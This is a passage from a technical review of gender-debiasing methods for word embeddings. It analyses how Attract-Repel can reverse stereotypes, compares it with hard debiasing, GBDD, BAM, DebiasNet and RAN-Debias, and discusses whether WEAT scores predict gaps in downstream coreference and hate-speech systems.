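In the four-word example, these higher weights would still be too low. After the first step, when the score is almost 0, *career* has a net pull of about 3.5 towards *she*. The penalty pulls each vector back with a strength no greater than its weight, so a weight of 0.1 is about 35 times too weak to hold *career* there. Once all the comparisons have passed and the other pulls have stopped, the penalty can draw the vectors back, but only until a comparison fails again, which happens while the bias is still reversed. Longer lists may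 behave differently, because many of their pulls cancel out and a moderate penalty may outweigh what remains.

Katô and Miyao explain in a footnote that they tried no lower weights because a weight of $10^{-3}$ "did not yield much debiasing (and over-biasing) effect compared to" $10^{-2}$. This could mean that the vectors hardly changed at $10^{-3}$, or that they changed only slightly more than at $10^{-2}$.

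The second reading fits the formula. The penalty is the only term that directly opposes movement from the starting point, so lowering its weight should allow more debiasing. At $10^{-2}$, however, its pull is only 1 percent of the strongest pull between two words, so lowering the weight further has little effect. If so, the default of $10^{-9}$ should behave much like $10^{-3}$, and the penalty did practically nothing to keep the 2021 vectors near balance.

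### The limit of five iterations

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues limited Attract-Repel to five iterations. If an iteration is one pass through the lists, this is the standard length of training. But Katô and Miyao describe the procedure as running the algorithm several times until a condition was met, which suggests up to five complete runs, or 25 passes.

Mrkšić and colleagues chose five passes because that was enough for the updates to converge, so even a run this short is roughly complete rather than stopped early.

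Stereotype lists also give each word far more updates over five epochs than a thesaurus does. Vulić and Mrkšić had an average of 11.7 synonyms and 6.5 antonyms per word, so a typical word took part in about 91 pair comparisons over five epochs. With 300 words in each set, *career* has 300 attract partners and 300 repel partners, so it takes part in 3,000 comparisons. If the gradient stays steady, AdaGrad's shrinking steps add up to about $2\sqrt{n}$ base steps after $n$ updates, so *career* could move about six times as far as the typical thesaurus word.

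If the goal is neutral vectors, a better stopping rule would be to compute the raw WEAT statistic after every epoch, using words that are not in the constraint pairs, and keep the vectors whose score is closest to 0. Each word's own score also needs checking, because the total can be 0 when some words still follow the stereotype and others now go against it.

### Collisions within a batch

Most candidates for a negative example in a thesaurus batch are unrelated to the word being compared, but a stereotype batch has no unrelated words. Its 100 pairs fill 200 places, about 50 from each of the four sets, so every negative example is a career, family, male or female word. The effect of the pair *career*–*she* on *career* depends on which word is closest.

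| Closest word to *career* in the batch | Movement of *career* if the comparison fails |
|---|---|
| *he* | Towards *she* and away from *he* |
| *business* | Towards *she* and away from *business* |
| *woman* | Towards *she* and away from *woman* |
| a second copy of *career* | Towards *she* only |

The first row shows the intended effect of debiasing. But in ordinary vectors, the closest word is more likely to be another career word, such as *business*. The pair then separates two related words whose closeness has nothing to do with gender.

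In the third row, *career* moves away from a word it is also supposed to approach. If *career*–*she* and *career*–*woman* are in the same batch, the first pair requires *she* to be closer to *career* than *woman* is by 0.6, and the second requires the reverse. No arrangement satisfies both, so the two hinges for *career* always add up to at least 1.2. If *she* and *woman* are the two closest words to *career*, the hinges also cancel each other's effect on it, because one pulls it towards *she* and away from *woman* while the other does the opposite.

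The limit of −1.2 is therefore not a firm prediction for long lists. Once the closest word to *career* in most batches is a female word, the pulls towards some female words largely offset the pushes away from others, and *career* may stop well short of the full margin. Its nearest gender words are then female instead of male, so this mechanism still tends to produce some reversal.

### Repeated words

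The case in the last row of the table is common when the lists are short. With eight words in each set, a random batch almost certainly contains *career* more than once, but with 300, a batch that contains *career* has about an 8 percent chance of containing it again.

A copy has a cosine of 1 with the original, so it is always the closest candidate unless the program excludes it. The hinge then becomes 0.6 + 1 − cos(*career*, *she*), which no longer includes a comparison with *he* and is never below 0.6. *Career* therefore keeps moving towards *she* until the two vectors point the same way. In the four-word example, this would happen to both attract pairs, and the WEAT statistic would be 2cos(*he*, *she*) − 2. If *he* and *she* had a cosine of 0.7, the statistic would be −0.6. The stereotype would still reverse, but not necessarily by the full 1.2.

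If the loss uses dot products, a copy also lets training lower the loss by shortening the vector, because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. Vulić and colleagues mention that the procedure resets all vectors to length 1 after each epoch, which would undo the shortening.

Mrkšić and colleagues draw negative examples from "the remaining in-batch vectors", which could mean every other position in the batch or only positions that hold a different word. *Attract-Repel*, Mrkšić's public code repository, describes the settings but not how the code treats repeated words. The question affects both debiasing studies, because rimusa used that code, updated for Python 3, for the Spanish experiments, and Katô and Miyao list the same script among their tools. Anyone who reuses it with stereotype lists should check how it selects negative examples, or build batches in which no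 word appears twice.

### Shared partners and changed clusters

Pairing every word in one set with every word in another also draws together words that are not paired with each other. *Salary* and *geometry* are both in the merged career, math and science set, so they have the same female attract partners and the same male repel partners. If each comes within 20° of *she*, they can be at most 40° apart, however different their meanings are. When one serves as the negative example for the other, the attract term pushes them apart, so the formula alone does not determine how close they end up.

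The four sets of words tend to form two groups, with career, math and science words near the female words, and family and arts words near the male words. The original vectors had the opposite grouping.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose Attract-Repel and dataset balancing, which removes selected sentences before training, partly because both move many words in relation to one another, whereas methods based on projection leave the clusters intact. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together, and confirmed that the clusters had changed.

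The change in the t-SNE clusters agrees with the derivation but does not test its main prediction, because the clusters would change whether the stereotype disappeared or reversed. Distances between groups in a t-SNE plot are not reliable enough to tell these outcomes apart. Counting how many of each career word's nearest gender words are male, before and after the edit, would distinguish them.

### Checking for lost meaning

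If *career* moves away from *business*, or *salary* moves towards *geometry*, the vectors lose information unrelated to stereotypes. Neither study reports a test of general word meaning on its edited vectors. Katô and Miyao did run their coreference systems on a standard test set, which can show whether a system still works but not whether individual words have kept their meanings.

This omission makes the results harder to interpret, because if a system becomes less accurate for one group after the edit, the cause could be the intended change in bias or accidental damage to words the system needs.

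*Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016) provides an example of a better check, though it tested a different debiasing method, which applies a single transformation to the whole space. Crowd workers suggested words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, and the researchers kept 88 for testing. After debiasing, most of the 88 lay near the midpoint between *he* and *she*, and the variance of their projections fell from 0.02 to 0.001. A random sample of other words changed much less. The researchers then tested the vectors on standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy.

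Part of this would have been easy with Attract-Repel, because Mrkšić included SimLex-999, WordSim-353 and SimVerb, a similarity test for verbs, with the code. But the overall scores could stay nearly the same even if the edited words had lost much of their meaning. Stereotype lists contain at most a few hundred words per set, so most of the words in these tests would probably keep their original vectors.

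A proper check would separately score the test pairs in which one or both words have moved. It would also test distinctions within each set, such as whether *physics* is still closer to *chemistry* than to *salary*, and whether *uncle* is still closer to *grandfather* than to *poetry*. Running the same edit on randomly chosen word sets of equal size would help separate the effect of changing a stereotype from the effect of moving so many vectors.

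### Words outside the lists

Debiasing doesn't move unlisted words, so it can separate them from listed words of similar meaning. Suppose the four-word example also contained *vocation*, an unlisted word that began at 30°, the same direction as *career*. The table compares the two words before the edit and after six steps. The score is the cosine with *he* minus the cosine with *she*.

| | Angle before | Angle after | Score before | Score after |
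|---|---|---|---|---|
| career (listed) | 30.0° | 76.8° | 0.37 | −0.61 |
| vocation (not listed) | 30.0° | 30.0° | 0.37 | 0.30 |

*Career* now leans strongly towards *she*. *Vocation* keeps most of its lean towards *he*, and its score has changed only because *he* and *she* have moved. *Career* and *vocation* began in the same direction and are now 47° apart, so a program that looks up the neighbours of *career* may no longer find *vocation*. Running WEAT on the listed words would show a complete reversal but miss the stereotype that remains in the rest of the vocabulary.

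Longer lists reduce this problem by including more of the near-synonyms, but they also require more updates per word and contain more mistakes. Ponti and colleagues point out that post-specialisation works with any method of this kind, so it could extend the edit to the remaining words. However, it would extend a reversed stereotype as easily as a neutral result.

Attract-Repel starts from a finished list with one vector per word, so moving *child* does not move *childish*, even with fastText vectors, where the two words share strings of letters. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that this sharing makes fastText harder to debias, but they debias by changing the training text and learning the vectors again.

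## Other ways to debias word vectors, and how they differ

The Attract-Repel loss can reverse a stereotype because it stays high even when career and family words are equally close to male and female words. Other researchers have built neutrality into their formulas, but they define it differently, and each definition leaves a different part of the bias in place.

### Removing a gender direction

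Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, hard debiasing, in the same 2016 paper as the *homemaker* analogy. They assumed that a single direction in the vector space captures most of the difference between male and female words. One pair such as *man* and *woman* would give a poor estimate of that direction, since *man* is also an exclamation and a verb. They therefore took the vector differences for ten pairs, including *she*–*he* and *daughter*–*son*, and used the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. Below, $g$ is this direction scaled to length 1.

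The first step, neutralising, subtracts a word's component along $g$ and restores the vector to length 1:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along $g$, by equal amounts on either side of zero. If $\mu$ is the average of the two vectors, a subscript $g$ marks the component along $g$, and $\nu=\mu-\mu_g$, each word in the pair becomes

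$$w\leftarrow\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\|w_g-\mu_g\|}.$$

After both steps, *babysit* is exactly as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*.

In the four-word example, with *he* at 0° and *she* at 90°, neutralising moves both *career* (from 30°) and *family* (from 60°) to 45°. The WEAT statistic falls from 0.73 to 0, and repeating the step changes nothing. The two words also become identical, but only because removing $g$ from a plane leaves a single dimension. In a 300-dimensional space, 299 dimensions remain, so neutralised words can still differ.

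Hard debiasing also changes words that nobody has listed. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gender-specific words to exempt, such as *queen* and *brother*, and neutralised everything else. They picked 218 of the exempt words by hand and trained a classifier on them, which extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors. Hard debiasing would therefore change *vocation* as well as *career*, whereas Attract-Repel would leave *vocation* unchanged if only *career* were in its word pairs.

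To test the result, they used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to *she* and *he* and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 percent. Scores on two word-similarity tests and an analogy test changed by less than half a point. A softer version, which changes the vectors less, also removed less of the bias. Equalising has a drawback, because *grandfather* has a sense that *grandmother* lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and the step erases that difference.

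### Words that still sit together

Hard debiasing barely changes how close neutral words are to one another. For two words of length 1, the cosine after neutralising is

$$\cos(w',v')=\frac{w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)}{\sqrt{1-(w\cdot g)^2}\,\sqrt{1-(v\cdot g)^2}}.$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with $g$ across 327 occupations. If two occupations have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and both lean towards women by that average amount, neutralising lowers their cosine to 0.497. If both leaned by 0.3, it would fall only to 0.451. *Nurse* can therefore be equally close to *he* and *she* and still have *receptionist* as a near neighbour.

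In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information survives in this way under two methods, hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe, by Zhao and colleagues, trains new GloVe vectors with most of the gender information confined to one coordinate, which a user can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg removed gender-specific words such as *mother* and ranked the rest by how far they originally leaned along the direction *he* minus *she*.

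In the first test, a clustering program divided the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups without being given their labels. In the second, a classifier learned from 1,000 labelled words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. The third measured the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

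| Test | Original vectors | Hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the first two tests, so most of the information is still there. Gonen and Goldberg also ran the three gender WEATs on the hard-debiased vectors, using first names to represent men and women. All three associations were still significant, although the one for science and arts was barely so ($p$ = 0.047).

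The clustering test partly detects ordinary meaning. The most male-leaning words included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and the most female-leaning ones included *bra*, *mums* and *breastfeeding*. Any good set of vectors would separate sport from clothing and childcare. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean towards men but are close to each other for other reasons.

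Gonen and Goldberg's practical concern still holds despite this objection. They imagine a program that sorts job applications and learns from biased past decisions. Even without the word *she*, it can learn to mark down one female-leaning word and extend the penalty to others nearby in the vector space. The harm to a rejected applicant is the same whether those words are close because of a stereotype or because of their subject.

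Attract-Repel would probably fail the clustering test as well, because career and family words stay apart even after their gender associations reverse. The clustering score could not show this reversal.

### More directions, or a different one

Another option is to remove several directions instead of one. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this on GloVe, word2vec and fastText in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*. The first principal component of their gender pairs explained about 48 percent of the variance in the differences between paired words, and the first ten explained more than 93 percent. Removing the first component brought direct bias (the average size of a neutral word's projection onto the gender direction) close to zero. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose as they removed further components. Removing each extra component also moved the vectors further from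 their original positions and left words with fewer of their old neighbours.

The result for direct bias is almost true by definition, because the edit deletes the direction that the score measures. The WEAT result is more informative because it shows that associations between words lie along many directions. However, Kresin and colleagues had no equivalent of the equalising step, which guarantees equal closeness to both words in a pair, so their WEAT scores do not describe the full 2016 method.

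Other methods learn which directions to remove. *INLP* trains a classifier to detect gender and removes the direction it relies on. *LEACE* changes the vectors so that no linear classifier, one that separates two groups with a flat boundary, can detect gender. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) contrasts the guarantees of these methods with hard debiasing, which leaves stereotypes that a classifier can still find. But Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier that can separate groups with a curved boundary, so even LEACE's guarantee does not cover their test.

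Lauscher and colleagues changed the direction itself. Their generalised bias-direction debiasing (GBDD) needs only the two target sets, such as science words and art words. It subtracts every art word from every science word, finds the main direction $b$ of those differences, and removes it from the whole vocabulary:

$$x\leftarrow x-(x\cdot b)\,b.$$

Here $b$ separates science from art, and $g$ separates women from men. The reasoning is that if science and art words no longer differ along $b$, they are less likely to differ in how close they are to men.

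Their second model, the bias-alignment model (BAM), borrows a technique for matching the vector spaces of two languages. It treats the science and art words as if they were translations of each other and looks for the rotation or reflection $W$ that best maps one set onto the other. If $X$ is the table of all the vectors, the new table is the average of the old one and its mapped copy:

$$X'=\tfrac12\,(X+XW).$$

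The averaging step debiases the vectors. The mapped copy alone would be just as biased as the original, since a rotation or reflection preserves every distance.

### Making the distances equal

DebiasNet, the third model from Lauscher and colleagues, is the closest relative of Attract-Repel. They based it on semantic specialisation, including the networks that Glavaš and Vulić trained on synonyms and antonyms, but replaced those word pairs with triples. Each triple contains a word $t_1$ from T1, a word $t_2$ from T2 and an attribute word $a$. A neural network with five hidden layers gives every word a new vector, and training reduces

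$$L_D=\big(d(t_1',a')-d(t_2',a')\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is 1 minus the cosine and primes mark the new vectors. The attribute words form one pool that contains male and female words together. The user therefore does not have to specify which target set goes with which gender, as the Attract-Repel pairing rule requires.

In the four-word example, the WEAT statistic is

$$\big[\cos(\text{career},\text{he})-\cos(\text{family},\text{he})\big]-\big[\cos(\text{career},\text{she})-\cos(\text{family},\text{she})\big],$$

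and the loss squares each bracket. When the loss is zero, the statistic is zero too. If *career* overshoots and comes closer to *she* than *family* is, the loss rises again and pulls it back. The Attract-Repel loss would keep falling at that point.

Hard debiasing defines neutrality differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted *career* to be as close to *he* as to *she*, whereas Lauscher and colleagues wanted *career* and *family* to be equally close to *he*. If both words were at 30°, Lauscher and colleagues' loss would be zero, even though both words would be closer to *he* than to *she*.

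The equality loss would also be zero if every word had the same vector, which would make the vectors useless. A second term prevents this by charging the three words for moving away from their original vectors:

$$L_R=d(t_1,t_1')+d(t_2,t_2')+d(a,a').$$

The full loss is $L_D+\lambda L_R$, with $\lambda=0.2$, a weight large enough to affect the result, unlike Attract-Repel's $10^{-9}$. If *he* and *she* stay in place and the network can put *career* and *family* anywhere in the plane, the loss is lowest when those two words are a little over 1° either side of 45°, where the WEAT statistic is 0.07. About a tenth of the original stereotype remains, and it is not reversed.

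### How the three models compare

Lauscher and colleagues tested all three models on WEAT 8, the gender test for science and arts, and on WEAT 1, which measures how strongly flowers and insects are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. They also adapted Gonen and Goldberg's tests to check whether a program could still tell the two target sets apart. The table gives their results for fastText vectors. An asterisk marks a WEAT effect size that they could not distinguish from chance, and the SimLex-999 scores are for the vectors edited for gender.

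| Vectors | WEAT 8 | Clusters (%) | Classifier (%) | WEAT 1 | Clusters (%) | Classifier (%) | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.30 | 100 | 100 | 1.67 | 95.7 | 100 | 0.382 |
| GBDD | 0.96 | 62.9 | 50.0 | 0.08* | 56.0 | 53.1 | 0.384 |
| BAM | 0.10* | 99.8 | 100 | 1.57 | 95.7 | 100 | 0.377 |
| DebiasNet | 0.05* | 99.8 | 100 | 0.18* | 95.7 | 100 | 0.341 |
| DebiasNet, then GBDD | 0.11* | 65.8 | 50.3 | −0.08* | 54.6 | 52.0 | 0.339 |

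DebiasNet is the only single model here that brings both WEAT scores down to chance level, but it leaves the two target sets as easy to separate as before. With GBDD, a classifier can no longer tell science words from art words in the gender test, but the WEAT score remains significant. This may be partly because shrinking all the associations equally doesn't change the effect size.

The ranking of the methods depends on the vectors. On GloVe, DebiasNet lowered the gender effect size only from 1.28 to 0.83, although this too was indistinguishable from chance. For flowers and insects, GBDD reached chance level on all three kinds of vectors, while DebiasNet's scores remained significant on GloVe (0.55) and word2vec (0.60).

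Making the target sets inseparable may not be desirable. Lauscher and colleagues point out that someone may want insects to seem as pleasant as flowers without making the two indistinguishable. Similarly, a program that sorts articles by subject needs the difference between science and art that GBDD removes, and a perfect clustering score for *physics* and *poetry* is poor evidence of gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg's version of the test, which groups words by their lean towards men or women, is closer to the problem they had in mind.

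DebiasNet also did the most damage to general meaning. The correlation with SimLex-999 fell from 0.382 to 0.341, and with WordSim-353 from 0.738 to 0.651, while GBDD left both almost unchanged. This is probably because the regulariser holds only the words in the training triples near their old positions, but the finished network moves the entire vocabulary.

DebiasNet can also reverse a bias, but for a different reason from Attract-Repel. Lauscher and colleagues aligned the vectors of six other languages with the English ones and applied the models they had trained on English. Italian began with an effect size of 0.10, no measurable bias, and DebiasNet moved it to −1.05, a significant association of science with women. BAM similarly moved German from 0.05 to −0.97. Lauscher and colleagues attribute this to the models learning a strong correction on biased vectors and then applying it to vectors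 that did not need it. Turkish started at 1.72 and remained significantly biased under every model.

### Equal distances in a conversational model

Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, carried the equal-distance idea over to DialoGPT, a small language model trained on Reddit conversations. Whenever a stereotypical attribute such as *dangerous* appears in the training text, they add

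$$\sum_{(t_1,t_2)}\big|\cos(t_1,a)-\cos(t_2,a)\big|$$

to the model's usual loss, where the pairs are terms such as *muslim* and *christian*. They compared this with an adaptation of hard debiasing and two other methods. To measure bias, they took stereotyped phrases from real Reddit comments, swapped the group named in each, and checked which version the model found more probable.

DialoGPT was significantly biased at first in two of five comparisons, Jews with Christians and Muslims with Christians. The equal-distance loss made only the first bias insignificant, while the hard-debiasing loss and a method that adds swapped sentences to the training text made both insignificant. In the other three comparisons, which showed no significant bias at first, all four methods tended to push the model towards the opposite stereotype, for instance by linking *nurse* with *father*. The equal-distance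 loss is unlikely to be the cause, since methods with very different formulas had the same effect. The equal-distance loss equalises cosines between vectors, which need not equalise the probabilities of whole phrases.

### Moving away from biased neighbours

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) responded to Gonen and Goldberg's objection in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*. Their method, RAN-Debias (repulsion, attraction and neutralisation), tries to separate words such as *nurse* and *receptionist* when their vectors are close because of gender.

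To find such neighbours, they used a measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed for indirect bias. It compares the cosine of two words before and after the removal of the gender direction:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{\cos(w,v)-\cos(w',v')}{\cos(w,v)}.$$

In the Google News vectors, $\beta$ is 67 percent for *receptionist* and *softball*, so gender accounts for most of their similarity. It is 0.6 percent for the two average occupations in the earlier calculation, which have a cosine of 0.5.

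RAN-Debias takes the 100 nearest neighbours of a word and selects those with a $\beta$ above 5 percent. If $S$ is this set and $w_d$ the new vector of the word, the loss is

$$\frac18\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}|\cos(w_d,n)|\;+\;\frac68\cdot\frac{1-\cos(w_d,w)}{2}\;+\;\frac18\,|\cos(w_d,g)|.$$

The first term, repulsion, is lowest when the word's vector is at a right angle to those of the selected neighbours. The second, attraction, ties the word to its original vector. The third is neutralisation, as in hard debiasing.

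RAN-Debias and Attract-Repel both have attraction and repulsion terms, but the terms work differently. In Attract-Repel, both act on listed pairs of words. In RAN-Debias, attraction keeps a single word near its starting point, as the penalty for moving does in Attract-Repel. Repulsion needs no list of pairs, because the method chooses which neighbours to repel by calculating $\beta$. Kumar and colleagues call the resemblance between the two methods superficial.

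The attraction term has three quarters of the weight, but its pull is zero at a word's starting point and grows with the angle the word has turned, so it holds the word less firmly than the weight suggests. If a word has a single selected neighbour 60° away, and neutralisation is ignored, attraction and repulsion balance once the word has turned about 19°, which lowers its cosine with the neighbour from 0.50 to 0.19.

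Kumar and colleagues used WordNet and the Oxford dictionary to decide which words to debias. They exempted names, very common function words and any word that both dictionaries define with a term such as *man* or *girl*. This left about 275,000 of the 323,000 words in their GloVe vocabulary to debias. On 704 test words, the rule was right 86 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the classifier from 2016.

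The table shows their main results on GloVe. The first column gives their own score for neighbours that are close because of gender, roughly the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours with a $\beta$ above 5 percent. The second column uses SemBias, a set of 440 questions that each offer four word pairs, and shows how often the pair most parallel to *he*–*she* was a stereotype, such as *doctor*–*nurse*.

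| Vectors | Biased neighbours | Stereotype chosen (%) | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.038 | 10.9 | 0.349 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.015 | 6.4 | 0.352 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.052 | 1.4 | 0.371 |
| RAN-Debias | 0.006 | 1.1 | 0.344 |

*Mother* fell from 27th to 144th among the neighbours of *nurse*, while *nurses* and *midwife* kept the first two places. Without the repulsion term, the neighbour score rises to 0.015, the same as for hard debiasing. Repulsion is therefore responsible for the improvement, but the score favours the method because it counts the kind of neighbour that the method pushes away. Kumar and colleagues did not report results for Gonen and Goldberg's clustering or classification tests, which would have been more independent of the method.

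They also tested the vectors in a coreference system. With GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit a gender stereotype than on sentences that contradict one. The gap shrank to 15.7 points with hard debiasing and 0.4 with RAN-Debias, which lowered the score on stereotypical sentences from 76.2 to 61.4 and raised the other from 46.0 to 61.8. However, they chose the weights in the loss using results on their evaluation tests, so tuning may partly explain why the gap is so close to zero.

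*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) argues that SemBias favours hard debiasing and RAN-Debias because both work directly on the difference between *he* and *she*. In its results, the stereotype was chosen 4 percent of the time with RAN-Debias and 8 percent with hard debiasing. With a variant called Double-Hard Debias, the stereotype was chosen 25 percent of the time and the correct pair 32 percent. Random guessing among four pairs would give 25 percent for each, so the poor score may mean that these vectors have lost most of the *he*–*she* distinction the test relies on, rather than that they contain a strong stereotype.

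### The methods side by side

Scores from different papers are hard to combine, partly because researchers disagree about what a test measures. The Embedding Coherence Test ranks a set of attribute words by their closeness to the average T1 word and again by their closeness to the average T2 word, and measures how well the two rankings agree. Lauscher and colleagues read a high score as low bias. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses the same test to check that debiasing preserves the vectors' structure. It compares three projection methods on vectors that combine gender and race, and removes directions for warmth and competence, two qualities by which people judge social groups. A partial projection changed neighbourhoods least, while the full projection was sometimes better for analogies.

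Public software makes it easier to run several methods on the same vectors. The tool by Friedrich and colleagues includes GBDD and BAM but not DebiasNet. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025) describe *WEFE*, a Python library that combines bias measures with debiasing methods. WEFE's October 2022 release announcement lists hard debiasing and RAN-Debias among its debiasing methods.

| Method | Input needed | What moves | Optimum | Known weakness |
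|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | Gendered pairs and a list of words to exempt | All neutral words and the gendered pairs | Each neutral word equally close to both words in a pair | Words with the same stereotype stay neighbours |
| GBDD | Two target sets | Whole vocabulary | No difference along the main direction between the target sets | Can leave a significant WEAT score and erase differences of subject |
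| BAM | Two target sets | Whole vocabulary | Average of the space and its aligned copy | Target sets stay separable, and results vary between tests |
| DebiasNet | Two target sets and one pool of attributes | Whole vocabulary | Both target sets almost equally far from each attribute | Target sets stay separable, and word similarity suffers |
| RAN-Debias | Gendered pairs and dictionaries | All words that the dictionaries do not mark as gendered | A compromise between leaving biased neighbours and staying in place | Finds biased neighbours only through the gender direction |
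| Attract-Repel | Two target sets, each matched with an attribute set | Listed words only | Each target set closer to the opposite attribute set | Can reverse the stereotype, and misses unlisted words |

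## Whether changing the vectors changes a system's behaviour

WEAT is an intrinsic measure, computed from the vectors alone. An extrinsic measure compares the errors that a finished system makes for different groups of people, such as how often a filter misses abuse aimed at men and at women. Debiasing word vectors helps a system's users only if lowering the intrinsic score also lowers the extrinsic one.

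In a conference paper from August 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used Attract-Repel to test whether changing the vectors changes a system's behaviour, and found no consistent relation. In 2024 Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with word lists matched to each task. They found a strong relation for coreference and a weak one for hate speech.

### Gaps in precision and recall

Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. A hate speech detector with low precision flags harmless tweets, and one with low recall misses hateful ones. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

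The extrinsic measures in both studies are differences in these figures between two groups. For English hate speech, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled the test tweets by target by hand, then subtracted the figure for tweets aimed at women from the figure for tweets aimed at men. In the version that Katô and Miyao used, 1,837 tweets target men, 1,594 target women and 11,569 target neither. Katô and Miyao added a racial gap, between tweets that a language model of dialects classed as white-sounding and tweets it classed as African-American-sounding.

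A precision gap is harder to interpret than a recall gap because it also depends on how common hate speech is among the tweets about each group. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones for both groups. If 400 of 1,000 tweets about men are hateful, it flags 320 correctly and 60 wrongly, a precision of 84 percent. If only 200 of 1,000 tweets about women are hateful, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, a precision of 67 percent. The gap is 17 points even though the detector's error rates are the same for both groups, and editing the vectors would not change the share of hateful tweets in the test.

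In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) showed that the balance of men and women in a test set can greatly change a measurement of gender bias. They tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and correlated its gender gap in each occupation with the share of women in that occupation's training data. For precision, the correlation was 0.71. When they balanced men and women within every occupation of the test set, the same classifier's correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. For recall, it only fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

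### The WinoBias gap

In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built the WinoBias test to check whether coreference systems rely on stereotypes when they link a pronoun to an occupation. It has 3,160 sentences and 40 occupations, each mostly male or mostly female according to US labour statistics.

WinoBias includes the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and a copy with *she* in place of *he*. The pronoun refers to the physician in both, so a system that ignores stereotypes should do equally well on both. The version with *he* is pro-stereotypical and the version with *she* is anti-stereotypical. The WinoBias gap is the score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones.

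This is a Type 1 sentence, which only knowledge of the world can resolve. Type 2 sentences also contain a grammatical clue, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient." If *him* meant the secretary, the sentence would need *himself*. Systems usually show smaller gaps on Type 2 sentences.

Zhao and colleagues found an average gap of 21.1 F1 points across three systems. They then retrained a neural system after changing its word vectors, its training text or both. The table gives the size of the gap in F1 points, regardless of direction.

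| Change to the neural system | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced with placeholders | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Placeholders and hard-debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Placeholders and added gender-swapped text | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The second and third rows differ only in the vectors, so the vectors caused much of the Type 1 gap. Overall accuracy on ordinary text stayed almost the same. In both rows with debiased vectors, the small Type 2 gap runs against the stereotype.

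Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming that debiasing vectors reduces bias in applications, but this experiment is an example. They also left out hard debiasing because words with the same stereotype remain neighbours after it, so they expected it to change WEAT without changing a system's behaviour. In this system, however, it cut the Type 1 gap by almost two thirds. The test depends on how close *nurse* is to *he* and *she*, so its remaining closeness to *receptionist* evidently doesn't do much harm.

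*Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) gives similar evidence for a system that also uses a language model's context-dependent vectors. Debiasing only the static vectors reduced the WinoBias gap. Methods that target a word's direct link to gender worked better on this test than those that target its biased neighbours.

### Dataset balancing and the 2021 design

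Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used dataset balancing alongside Attract-Repel to produce vectors with different levels of bias. Balancing changes the text before the vectors are trained on it. They removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper," to debias the vectors, or some that contradict one, such as the same sentence with *he*, to over-bias them.

Less than 5 percent of the text was removed, so that the change in size would not affect the result. Removing text requires training new vectors for every level of bias, so this method suits a company that trains its own, while Attract-Repel suits one that downloads finished vectors.

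Balancing is based on which words occur together in a sentence, regardless of what the sentence means. Katô and Miyao define a sentence as stereotypical if it contains a word from T1 and one from A1, or a word from T2 and one from A2. "He thanked the executive" would count as linking men with careers even if the executive was a woman.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText vectors on about 440 million words of Wikipedia for coreference, and on 38 million words of English tweets and 143 million words of Spanish tweets for tweet classification. They then trained a system for each task, keeping the vectors fixed. The coreference system was the neural one that Zhao and colleagues had tested, and the tweet classifier was a small neural network. They plotted WEAT against the system's gap for every combination of task, vector type, WEAT test, and precision or recall, which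 gave 12 plots for each English task and 8 for Spanish, 32 in all.

### No relation that held throughout

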